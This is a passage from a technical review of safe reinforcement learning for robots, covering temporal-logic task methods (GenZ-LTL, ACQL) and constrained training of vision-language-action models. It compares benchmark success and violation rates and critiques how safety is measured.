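Guarantees are also possible if the designer knows something about the environment, such as the smallest nonzero transition probability. Palasamudram and colleagues replace this knowledge with a series of guesses. At stage k, their algorithm assumes that the smallest probability is at least 1/2^k and gathers enough data to find a nearly optimal policy under that assumption. As k grows, the guess eventually becomes small enough to be correct, and the permitted error shrinks. They prove that, with probability 1, every policy after some stage is exactly optimal.

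That stage depends on unknown features of the environment, so the designer cannot tell when training has reached it. The proof also covers only problems with finitely many states and actions. Robots usually have continuous positions and speeds, and *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* describes learning guarantees for LTL in such settings as an open problem.

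## What experiments with temporal-logic tasks show

A run of a temporal-logic task can satisfy the formula, violate it, or do neither before time runs out. Two algorithms from 2025, GenZ-LTL and Automaton Constrained Q-Learning (ACQL), completed far more of their test tasks than most of the methods they were compared with. Only the GenZ-LTL paper reports all three outcomes.

### GenZ-LTL: one subgoal at a time

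*One Subgoal at a Time* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2025) presents GenZ-LTL, which trains a single policy that can follow formulas it has never seen. GenZ-LTL translates a formula into an automaton and looks for paths to acceptance. Each step along a path becomes a reach-avoid subgoal, with one condition to bring about and a set of conditions to avoid in the meantime. For example, the formula "avoid yellow until you reach either magenta or a place where blue and green overlap" gives the robot a choice of two subgoals, magenta and the overlap, and it must avoid yellow either way.

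During training, the agent practises a series of random subgoals and receives a reward of 1 for each one it reaches. Entering a region it should avoid ends the episode. Guo and colleagues treat avoidance as a hard constraint because later success cannot undo a violation of a requirement such as "avoid yellow until magenta". The agent learns a reachability value V_h, which represents the worst violation ahead, and a separate Lagrange multiplier λ for each state. When it follows a formula, it pursues the subgoal with the highest V_r − λV_h, where V_r is the expected return.

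GenZ-LTL also simplifies the agent's observations. The robot has a separate set of distance readings for each colour. GenZ-LTL merges these into two sets, one for the region to reach and one for the nearest region to avoid, so the policy does not have to distinguish between colours. In tests, it succeeded in 96 percent of episodes with four colours and 93 percent with ten.

### Success, violation and neither

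The main navigation tests use ZoneEnv, where a simulated robot has up to 1,000 steps to move among coloured regions in random positions. Guo and colleagues compared GenZ-LTL with four earlier methods:

- LTL2Action gives the policy the part of the formula that remains to be satisfied.
- GCRL-LTL uses a rule of thumb to choose a sequence of subgoals.
- DeepLTL gives the policy the whole sequence of subgoals.
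- RAD-embeddings gives the policy a compact numerical description of the automaton, learned in advance.

The table shows results as success / violation / neither for the four hardest navigation formulas. Each formula had five training runs, with 100 episodes per run. The last column shows results for the third of these formulas alone.

| Method | Average of four formulas | Third formula only |
|---|---|---|
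| GenZ-LTL | 98% / 1% / 1% | 97% / 1% / 2% |
| DeepLTL | 87% / 3% / 10% | 78% / 12% / 10% |
| RAD-embeddings | 70% / 0% / 30% | 62% / 2% / 36% |

RAD-embeddings appears to be very safe but often fails to finish. LTL2Action's result on the fourth formula was even more extreme. It succeeded in 3 percent of episodes, committed violations in 2 percent, and did neither in the remaining 95 percent. By violation rate alone, LTL2Action would rank close to GenZ-LTL.

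However, the low violation rates partly reflect how the formulas are written. The fourth formula says that the robot must eventually visit blue and then avoid yellow until it reaches green, with further steps after that. If the robot enters yellow too early, it can return to blue and start again. The whole formula is a liveness property, so no finite run can violate it. The same is true of the first two formulas. Some of the episodes in the "neither" group may therefore include visits to regions that the robot was supposed to avoid at the time, and they are not necessarily safe non-completions. (GCRL-LTL has reported violation rates of 8 to 11 percent on these three formulas, which is puzzling. Its program may count violations differently.)

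The third formula gives a better comparison because it begins with "avoid magenta and yellow until blue", which a robot can permanently violate. RAD-embeddings violated the formula in only 2 percent of episodes but still left 36 percent unfinished, so it does seem to be cautious or slow. LTL2Action violated the formula in 49 percent of episodes.

The difference matters even more in a test with a four-legged robot. On the three formulas that no finite run can violate, DeepLTL had 0 percent success and 0 percent violations, while GenZ-LTL succeeded in 93 to 95 percent of episodes. On the third formula, DeepLTL never succeeded and had 39 percent violations. Its 0 percent violation rates on the other formulas are therefore not evidence of safe behaviour. An episode can also end when the robot falls headfirst, and such falls may be among the episodes counted as neither successes nor violations.

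Some unfinished episodes may only have needed more time. Across the four hard formulas, successful runs averaged 647 steps with RAD-embeddings and 409 with GenZ-LTL, out of a maximum of 1,000. In other unfinished episodes, the agent may have been going back and forth. In LetterWorld, a grid of letters, DeepLTL succeeded more often when it chose its actions partly at random, which can free a stuck agent, but it also had more violations.

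In *SpecRLBench*, Guo, İşik and colleagues (2026), the Boston University group behind GenZ-LTL, tested the same five methods on more tasks. With formulas unlike those used in training, RAD-embeddings had 69 percent success and 15 percent violations in ZoneEnv, and 75 percent success and 2 percent violations on a simulated robot arm. GenZ-LTL reached 96 percent success in ZoneEnv and practically 100 percent on the arm, with at most 1 percent violations. In LetterWorld, though, GenZ-LTL's success rate fell as the formulas became longer and listed more letters to avoid.

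*SpecRLBench* also includes tasks for several robots, some of which require all of them to be in the same region at once. GenZ-LTL succeeded in 69 percent of these cooperative episodes and violated the formula in 1 percent. The robots had learned to work alone and could not communicate, so one robot could not wait for another. The other 30 percent of episodes were unfinished at least partly because the robots could not coordinate, a problem that loosening a safety limit would not fix.

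### Switching subgoals

A robot can also fail to finish because it pursues an impossible goal. Guo and colleagues tested this with the formula about yellow, magenta and the overlap of blue and green. They placed the blue and green regions closer to the robot than magenta, but with no overlap between them. Agents usually tried to reach the overlap first. Those using the earlier methods could not give up on it and got stuck, although they could have satisfied the formula by going to magenta.

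GenZ-LTL abandons a subgoal after

(1 + ε) μ

steps, where μ is the longest time that any subgoal took at the end of training and ε is a safety margin. If μ were 200 and ε were 0.5, for example, the agent would try for 300 steps, mark the overlap as unreachable and turn to magenta. It keeps avoiding yellow during the first attempt, so switching does not break the formula.

The agent cannot tell from a timeout whether a subgoal is impossible or unusually slow, so it may discard one it could have reached. If no subgoals are left, it reports failure. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the formula may still be satisfiable at that point, because an earlier choice may have made the solution unreachable.

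*Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2026) tests this weakness. In its version of ZoneEnv, entering a purple region removes every green region for the rest of the episode. For the formula "eventually visit purple and eventually visit green", the robot must therefore visit green first. GenZ-LTL succeeded in only 51 percent of episodes, about what it would achieve by picking the order at random. DeepLTL and StructLTL, the method introduced in the paper, both take later subgoals into account, and they succeeded in 90 and 95 percent of episodes, respectively. On a longer formula, GenZ-LTL's success rate was 13 percent and StructLTL's was 81 percent. Subgoal switching cannot help after the wrong choice, because the green regions no longer exist.

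### Tasks that never end

An agent can never finish a task such as "keep visiting blue and green forever", so these tests have no success rate. Guo and colleagues ran each policy for 10,000 steps, ten times the length used in training, and measured progress and violations. The table counts progress only in runs without a violation.

| Task | GenZ-LTL | DeepLTL | GCRL-LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep visiting blue and green, avoid yellow and magenta | 55 rounds, 7% violations | 30 rounds, 39% | 30 rounds, 37% |
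| Keep visiting blue, yellow and green, avoid magenta | 33 rounds, 3% | 16 rounds, 38% | 15 rounds, 40% |
| Reach yellow and stay there, avoid the other colours | 8,136 steps in place, 3% | 7,337 steps, 13% | 5,584 steps, 14% |

GenZ-LTL made more progress and had far fewer violations than the other methods on all three tasks. The other methods' high violation rates could reflect a constant risk per step over a long run. At constant risk, a 39 percent violation rate over 10,000 steps corresponds to about 5 percent per 1,000 steps.

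### Where GenZ-LTL's advantage comes from

None of the four earlier methods has an explicit safety constraint. They learn to avoid regions only because entering one can prevent success. GenZ-LTL has a hard constraint, but it also merges distance readings and handles one subgoal at a time, so its results may not be due to the constraint alone.

Guo and colleagues tried to separate these effects by placing a forbidden region directly between the robot and its goal. GenZ-LTL without the merged readings was safer than DeepLTL, and the full version did better still. This suggests that the constraint improves safety, but the reduced version also differed from DeepLTL in handling one subgoal at a time, so the comparison doesn't isolate the constraint's effect. A clean test would compare GenZ-LTL with and without the constraint, keeping everything else unchanged.

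In *Jaxolotl*, Jackermeier, Cloete and Abate (2026) point out that earlier comparisons used different environments, test procedures and code, so it was unclear whether the algorithms or the set-ups caused the differences in results. They rewrote six methods in one code base and trained each ten times. The table shows average success rates on tasks that can be finished.

| Method | ZoneEnv | Robot arm |
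|---|---|---|
| GenZ-LTL | 100% | 100% |
| GenZ-LTL without merged readings | 96% | 45% |
| StructLTL | 95% | 94% |
| DeepLTL | 92% | 51% |
| LTL2Action | 43% | 4% |

Without merged readings, GenZ-LTL keeps the hard constraint but did no better than DeepLTL on the robot arm, though both varied widely between training runs. The merged readings therefore explain most of GenZ-LTL's success on the arm. They depend on a hand-written rule for combining sensor data, which Jackermeier and colleagues could not apply in a warehouse task where the robot handles objects. Their comparison reports success but not violation rates, so it does not show how much the constraint reduces harm.

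### ACQL: learning progress and safety separately

ACQL learns one formula at a time and takes the formula's subgoals and safety rules from different parts of the automaton. Manganaris and colleagues train one network to predict the return of each action and another to predict the lowest safety score that will follow the action, where a negative score means a violation. The agent considers only actions with a predicted safety score above zero and takes the one with the highest predicted return. If no action qualifies, it takes the action with the highest predicted safety score.

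They compared ACQL with two methods for learning to satisfy a single formula. The Logical Options Framework (LOF) trains a separate policy for each subgoal and subtracts 1,000 from the reward for every unsafe step. CRM-RS gives extra rewards for progress through the automaton and ends the episode at a violation. The table shows success rates averaged over three simulated robots: a point mass, a quadcopter and a four-legged walker. Each method had five training runs per task and robot, with 16 test episodes per run.

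| Task | ACQL | LOF | CRM-RS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach two goals in order | 94% | 96% | 0.4% |
| Reach two goals in any order | 97% | 90% | 21% |
| Reach a goal, always avoid a region | 93% | 8% | 3% |
| Avoid a region until the first goal, then reach a second | 82% | 0% | 1% |
| Keep looping between two goals, always avoid a region | 74% | 0% | 0% |

LOF did about as well as ACQL on tasks without a region to avoid, but it almost always failed when the task included one. ACQL was not fully reliable either. On the fourth point-mass task, its success rate averaged 60 percent with a standard deviation of 54.8 points, which means that three training runs succeeded every time and two never did.

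The success rate doesn't show why a method failed. Manganaris and colleagues write that penalizing violations and ending episodes early did not reliably keep the robots out of the forbidden regions. That may well explain LOF's success rates of zero, but a penalty of 1,000 per unsafe step could also teach an agent to stay away from the goal. Violation rates would show which explanation is right.

Manganaris and colleagues also left out standard constrained algorithms such as CPO, arguing that these cannot handle LTL tasks without major changes and assume fixed safety rules. This is a good reason for the fourth task, where the rule disappears after the first goal, but a weak one for the third, which is an ordinary problem with one goal and one fixed cost. Quint and colleagues had already combined automaton states with a Lagrange multiplier, so a constrained baseline for changing rules was feasible.

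They also trained ACQL to move a robot arm to three places in order inside a storage cabinet without touching the walls or table. It succeeded in all 16 simulated test episodes, and the same policy then controlled a real arm in a matching cabinet. They report no success rate for the real arm, so the test shows the transfer can work but not how often.

### Hindsight relabelling and worst-case safety

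Two parts of ACQL turned out to be essential. The first is hindsight relabelling. After an episode, the software rewrites the record as if the robot's final position had been the goal, and gives a reward of 1 for each step near it. A robot that misses its goal therefore still learns how to reach the place where it stopped. Without relabelling, ACQL's average success rate on the first four tasks fell from 91.5 to 12.9 percent.

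The second is the prediction of the lowest safety score. When Manganaris and colleagues replaced it with the usual discounted sum of costs, success on tasks with a safety rule fell from 75.4 to 4.6 percent, even with the best of the four cost limits they tried. They argue that the agent only needs to predict whether a violation lies ahead, which is easier to learn than the total of all future costs. The result applies to an agent that uses the prediction to rule out individual actions, so it doesn't show that summed costs work badly in methods such as CPO, which limit a policy's average cost.

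ACQL's success also depends heavily on the learning method. Without relabelling, the agent rarely completed the task, even though the formula, the automaton and the safety rules stayed the same.

### Changing the formula and keeping the algorithm

Neither the GenZ-LTL study nor the ACQL study compares training the same algorithm on the same task with a formula and with an ordinary reward and cost, so they cannot show how much temporal logic itself contributes. In the *Jaxolotl* results, success on the same robot-arm formulas ranged from 4 to 100 percent depending on the method, which shows that a formula alone does not ensure success.

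Ansarifard, Mancanelli and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing the formula's effect in *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies*. They train policies offline, meaning from recorded episodes with no further practice. LTLf is a version of LTL for runs that end, so "eventually reach the goal" is false if the run ends first. Their training objective is to minimise

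L = α L_logic + (1 − α) L_data.

L_data measures how badly the network predicts the recorded episodes. L_logic is −log p, where p is the estimated probability that episodes generated by the network satisfy the formula. The weight α sets the balance between the two.

The test was a small grid with goals and bombs. Ansarifard and colleagues trained a Decision Transformer, a network that predicts the next action from the episode so far, with two different formulas. One said only "never hit a bomb", and the other added "eventually reach a goal". Both formulas led to the same behaviour:

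| Logic weight α | Behaviour | "Never hit a bomb" | "Never hit a bomb and reach a goal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.4 | Hits a bomb | Violated | Violated |
| 0.6 | Avoids bombs, never reaches a goal | Satisfied | Not satisfied |
| 0.8 | Avoids bombs and reaches a goal | Satisfied | Satisfied |

At a weight of 0.6, only the second formula counts the unfinished episodes as failures. But adding the goal requirement made no visible difference in training. At 0.6, the agent still failed to reach a goal when the formula required one, and at 0.8 it reached a goal even without that requirement. The results are so uniform that each trained policy may have repeated one route. Each setting also had only three training runs.

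The gains were much smaller with a Trajectory Transformer, which predicts states and rewards as well as actions. With the safety formula and a weight of 0.8, the agent hit a bomb in 47.0 percent of episodes, down from 64.7 percent, but reached a goal in only 2.7 percent. It did neither in about half of all episodes. With the combined formula and the best weight, 0.1, the share of episodes that satisfied the formula rose from 1.8 to 4.7 percent, but the agent still hit a bomb in 65 percent. Ansarifard and colleagues did not compare either network with an existing safe-learning method.

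## Measuring safe completion, with evidence from robot models

An episode can end in four ways, depending on whether the agent completes the task and whether it breaks a safety rule.

| | No violation | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed | Safe success | Unsafe success |
| Task not completed | Safe non-completion | Unsafe failure |

The GenZ-LTL study needed only three rates because a run that violates its formula cannot count as a success. Most robot benchmarks count every run that reaches the goal as a success, even if the robot knocks over a glass on the way. "Success" has this broader meaning below unless a study defines it differently.

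### What the usual averages leave out

The success rate is the sum of the table's top row, so it includes unsafe successes. The violation rate is the sum of the right-hand column. Both the violation rate and average cost can fall because a policy attempts less. Average return does not include violations, and it can be high even if the agent never finishes the task.

Reporting all four measures doesn't solve the problem. Both policies below succeed in 80 percent of episodes and break a rule in 20 percent.

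| Outcome | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe success | 80% | 60% |
| Unsafe success | 0% | 20% |
| Safe non-completion | 0% | 20% |
| Unsafe failure | 20% | 0% |

If each completed task earns a reward of 1 and each episode with a violation incurs a cost of 1, both policies also have an average return of 0.8 and an average cost of 0.2. But A finishes safely in 80 percent of episodes and B in 60 percent. For a success rate s and a violation rate v, the share of safe successes can range from max(0, s − v) to min(s, 1 − v). If a study also reports this share, readers can calculate the shares of the other three outcomes by subtraction.

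### Measures that combine task and safety

The safe-success rate is the share of all episodes that end in safe success. A policy can't raise it by waiting. However, the other three outcomes all count equally as failures, so the shortcut scores higher in the crossing example, as it does under a single temporal-logic formula.

The success-but-unsafe rate is the share of all episodes that end in unsafe success. It falls when a policy succeeds less often, and a robot that never moves gets a perfect score of zero. Dividing the rate by the success rate gives the share of successes that were unsafe. This measure is fairer to capable policies, but a policy that completes only the easiest 1 percent of episodes, all safely, still gets a perfect score.

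A third measure is the safety gained per unit of reward lost. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, compare each safe method with an unconstrained one:

ρ = percentage reduction in cost / percentage reduction in reward.

In the crossing example, replacing the shortcut with the detour cuts collisions by 87.5 percent and success by 16.7 percent, so ρ is 5.25. A robot that takes the detour once in a hundred episodes and the shortcut otherwise has the same ratio, because both reductions shrink in proportion, but it still collides in almost 40 percent of episodes. The ratio is therefore only useful for comparing policies that already meet the safety limit.

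Results from Papadopoulos and Vouros show two further problems with the ratio. They trained several methods on Safety-Gymnasium tasks using 40 human demonstrations and no information about costs. On CarPush2, where a two-wheeled robot pushes a box, the unconstrained algorithm earned a reward of 1.50 at a cost of 245. One method earned 1.15 at a cost of 179, for a ratio of 1.16. Their own method, SafeQIL, earned −0.62 at a cost of 57, for a ratio of 0.54. The ratio is higher for the method that cut cost slightly and lost little reward. It also exaggerates SafeQIL's loss, because the unconstrained reward is so close to zero that losing about 2 units counts as a 141 percent reduction.

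The human demonstrator earned 7.46 on the same task at zero cost, beating the unconstrained algorithm on both measures. Yet the formula gives the demonstrator a ratio of −0.25, lower than any trained method. A ratio of safety gained to reward lost makes no sense when no reward is lost, and several studies of robot models report such cases.

### Vision-language-action models

*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes the three parts of a vision-language-action model, the kind of robot policy that AEGIS shields. A visual encoder converts camera images into numerical features, a language model combines these with the written instruction, and an action decoder produces commands for the robot's joints or gripper.

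Developers usually train the first two parts on images and text from the internet, then train the model to imitate recorded robot demonstrations. In this second stage, training minimises

−Σ log π(a_t | observations so far, instruction),

where a_t is the demonstrator's action at step t. The model learns to make the demonstrated actions likely. This objective contains no cost, so an error that sends the arm into a glass may count no more than an equally large error in empty space.

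### Unsafe successes in capable models

Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how safely 24 robot models perform existing simulated tasks in *SafeVLA-Bench*. They wrote the safety rules in signal temporal logic. For example, contact forces must stay at or below 200 newtons, the robot must not push other objects more than 5 millimetres, and it must not tilt an object more than 15 degrees while carrying it. A run is safe if it satisfies every rule that applies to its task. The tilt rule does not apply when the robot has to put a bottle into a wine rack.

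Fifteen of the eighteen policies tested on tabletop tasks had success rates above 90 percent, but 18 to 28 percent of their episodes were unsafe. Each of the nine policies tested on kitchen tasks broke at least one rule in 38 to 56 percent of its successful runs. The table gives all four outcomes, calculated from the published rates, for four of the policies.

| Policy and tasks | Safe success | Unsafe success | Safe non-completion | Unsafe failure |
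|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-7B, tabletop | 58.6% | 10.8% | 18.8% | 11.8% |
| π0.5, tabletop | 75.2% | 21.4% | 2.4% | 1.0% |
| π0, kitchen | 20.1% | 12.3% | 24.0% | 43.6% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1, kitchen | 44.2% | 37.7% | 5.9% | 12.2% |

OpenVLA-7B and π0.5 have almost the same violation rate, about 22.5 percent, but π0.5 completes tasks safely much more often. Among the tabletop policies, OpenVLA-7B has both the lowest success-but-unsafe rate and the lowest safe-success rate. The same is true of π0 among the kitchen policies. Ranking by unsafe successes alone would therefore put the least useful policy in each group first.

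Within each group of tasks, more successful policies tended to be slightly safer. Across both benchmarks, 58 percent of failed runs broke a rule, compared with 22 percent of successful ones. Fan and colleagues also checked whether any policies seemed safe only because they did nothing. Runs in which the robot touched nothing made up at most 7.2 percent of a policy's safe failures on any group of tasks.

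The violation rates depend heavily on where the limits are set. On the tabletop tasks, the average share of unsafe episodes was 22 percent with the 200-newton limit, 39 percent with a 100-newton limit and 13 percent with a 500-newton limit. The simulator's contact forces may be inaccurate, and most tabletop force violations lasted only one control step.

In one kitchen task, moving an object from a drawer to the counter, every successful run by every policy broke a rule. The results don't show whether safety and success really conflict in this task or the rule is too strict for it.

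### Training robot models with constraints

*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied constrained reinforcement learning to a vision-language-action model. The researchers first looked for situations that bring out unsafe behaviour, then continued training the model with PPO and a Lagrange multiplier on cost. Their test, Safety-CHORES, places a simulated household robot among hazards such as blind spots, fragile collections and dangerous equipment. According to the project page, total cost fell by 83.58 percent and success rose by 3.85 percent compared with FLaRe, the best earlier method.

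*SafeDojo* (2026) moves the training into a learned world model, a network that predicts the video frames that would follow a series of robot movements. For each set of tasks, the developers train this model on 1,500 recorded simulator runs, half of them with collisions. The policy then proposes 16 ways to continue from the same starting image. One network estimates task progress from the predicted frames, and another estimates the probability of contact with an obstacle at each step. Each proposal receives the score

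A = A_reward − η A_cost,

where A_reward and A_cost measure how far its predicted reward and cost are above the group's average, in standard deviations. Training makes high-scoring proposals more likely. Gradient updates adjust the multiplier η to a limit of 0.2 on the average predicted cost.

The SafeDojo study compared several methods on tabletop tasks with an obstacle near the target object. All of the methods started from the same model, trained on collision-free demonstrations. The last column is the difference between the other two.

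| Method | Success | Safe success | Unsafe success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 52.1% | 39.0% | 13.1% |
| AEGIS | 32.4% | 28.5% | 3.9% |
| PPO, reward only | 54.1% | 39.9% | 14.2% |
| SafeVLA | 54.3% | 45.0% | 9.3% |
| WMPO (world model, reward only) | 60.6% | 44.9% | 15.7% |
| SafeDojo | 64.5% | 53.3% | 11.3% |

The comparison between PPO and SafeVLA shows the effect of constraints most clearly. Their success rates were nearly equal, but SafeVLA had a third fewer unsafe successes. SafeDojo had higher rates of success and safe success than WMPO, though the two methods differ in more than the constraint. AEGIS raised average success in the tests by Hu and colleagues, but here it lowered average success sharply and had the fewest unsafe successes.

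When the obstacles were further away but in the robot's path, SafeDojo's lead almost disappeared, with a safe-success rate of 49.6 percent compared with 49.5 percent for SafeVLA. On five tasks with real robot arms, SafeDojo had the best average rates, with 76 percent success and 70 percent safe success, but the number of trials was small.

### ShieldVLA

*ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) uses the two-part rule from reachability instead of penalising cost in every state. It trains the policy only for reward in states where a safety critic rates the policy's preferred action as safe enough, and only for safety elsewhere.

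The critic requires an estimate of how dangerous each camera image is, but the images are unlabelled. Tayal and Nambi therefore ask an existing vision-language model a fixed set of questions about each image, such as how close the nearest obstacle is and how much room the robot has to manoeuvre. They calibrate a weighted sum of the answers using one label per episode, which records whether anything unsafe happened. The finished policy runs without the critic or the vision-language model.

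The table gives success rate / average cost per episode over 200 test episodes.

| Task | Unconstrained | SafeVLA | ShieldVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car avoiding obstacles, seen from above | 8% / 45.7 | 22% / 2.66 | 32% / 1.30 |
| Wheeled robot in a cluttered room | 30% / 22.2 | 34% / 14.6 | 54% / 6.90 |
| Household navigation | 45% / 13.2 | 59% / 1.82 | 68% / 1.44 |
| Household fetching | 15% / 14.1 | 34% / 8.98 | 49% / 5.50 |
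| Arm reaching past an obstacle | 10% / 45.0 | 34% / 13.4 | 45% / 3.50 |

ShieldVLA's success rate averaged 13 percentage points higher than SafeVLA's. Tayal and Nambi also report that ShieldVLA cut safety cost by an average of 57 percent, but the reductions in the table average about 47 percent.

Success here means reaching the goal without any violation, so these figures are safe-success rates. A method could raise this rate by preventing violations in runs that already reached the goal, without reaching the goal more often. Tayal and Nambi do not report how often each policy reached the goal with or without violations, so their results can't show whether safety reduced completion.

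A comparison on the wheeled-robot task isolates the benefit of the two-part rule. It kept the same critic but used the critic's estimate as a penalty in every state. Success fell from 54 to 33 percent, and cost rose from 6.90 to 7.80. This supports the view that penalising cost everywhere can make a policy worse on both measures, although the comparison covers only one task.

### Why safety and success can rise together

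The SafeDojo and AEGIS studies both note that collisions can interfere with the task, for example by loosening the robot's grip. *Successful but Unsafe* (2026) tests this explanation with simulated agents that follow written directions through buildings. An added guard rejects risky forward moves, steers the agent away and then returns control to the original policy.

In tests under two sets of physics, the guard helped agents complete more tasks only where collisions had been stopping them. When collisions stopped an agent's forward motion, the guard raised success by 6.9 to 29.3 percentage points across five agents. When agents could slide along obstacles, the guard left success unchanged but raised the share of collision-free successes by 4.1 to 12.4 points.

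A policy that starts far below the trade-off curve can improve in both safety and task success before it reaches the point where more safety reduces success. In the ShieldVLA tests, the unconstrained policies finished safely in 8 to 45 percent of episodes, and SafeDojo's starting model did so in 39 percent. Improvements from such a low level are weak evidence about the shape of the curve.

Some conflict appears when the developers change parts of their own methods. Tayal and Nambi replaced the graded danger scores with a signal that only registers collisions. On three of the four tasks they tested, one version had the higher success rate and the other had the lower cost:

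| Task | Graded scores | Collision signal only |
|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot | 54% / 6.90 | 31% / 2.80 |
| Household fetching | 49% / 5.50 | 60% / 7.14 |
| Arm reaching | 45% / 3.50 | 25% / 1.20 |

Similarly, on one SafeDojo task, fixing the multiplier instead of adapting it raised success from 60 to 68 percent but lowered safe success from 48 to 46 percent. Unsafe successes rose from 12 to 22 percent. A heavier penalty, with the multiplier starting at 0.6 instead of 0.2, lowered both success (from 74 to 36 percent) and safe success (from 58 to 26 percent).

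Starting with a policy that already succeeds almost every time is more informative. Fan and colleagues did this with π0.5, which succeeded in 99.5 percent of episodes on one set of tabletop tasks. They collected 607 pairs of successful runs and trained the model to prefer the safe run in each pair over an unsafe one from the same starting position. Across three training runs, the average share of safe episodes rose from 85.0 to 90.8 percent, while success fell to 98.7 percent. The drop in success is less than two episodes in 200, so it could be due to chance.

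This is good evidence that even a capable policy can be made safer with little loss of task completion. But the method only learns from starting positions where the policy has already succeeded safely at least once. The drawer task would provide none, and safety and completion are most likely to conflict in tasks like that one. To measure the conflict, researchers would need to train strong policies at several cost limits, as in the comparison of multiplier rules, and record all four outcomes at each limit.

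### Lower cost from doing less

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, show how standard measures can improve while a policy becomes less active. They helped train simulated cars with CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a written description. Images that matched descriptions of good driving brought a small bonus, while those that matched descriptions of danger could raise the Lagrange multiplier.

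In the hardest of three driving settings, the share of episodes above the cost limit of 25 fell from 39.2 to 26.0 percent. The share of episodes with a cost above 100, counted as catastrophes, fell from 31.6 to 19.4 percent, and average return improved from −653 to −468. However, the share of episodes with no cost and a return below 20 rose from 5.2 to 28.6 percent. The remaining episodes within the cost limit fell from 55.6 to 45.4 percent of all episodes. Much of the apparent safety gain therefore seems to come from cars that achieved little, though a return below 20 does not necessarily mean that a car stood still.

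The method didn't help consistently either. In the easiest setting, the catastrophe rate rose from 14.0 to 32.7 percent, though each method had only three training runs. The middle setting showed no detectable change.

Tetteh and Fleming also tested whether CLIP gave advance warning of collisions in a racing task. Its danger scores were lower on average before a collision than at other times, and they had almost no effect on the multiplier. A description of danger therefore doesn't necessarily provide a useful warning, but this result doesn't rule out ShieldVLA's approach, which uses a different model, calibrates its answers and trains a critic to look ahead.

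No policy in the racing task completed even the first of seven stages in 1,000 test episodes. Across six methods, average cost rose almost in proportion to the distance driven, with a correlation of 0.98. Much of that correlation comes from two methods that drove much further than the rest. The other four drove similar distances, but their average costs still varied by a factor of 2.5.
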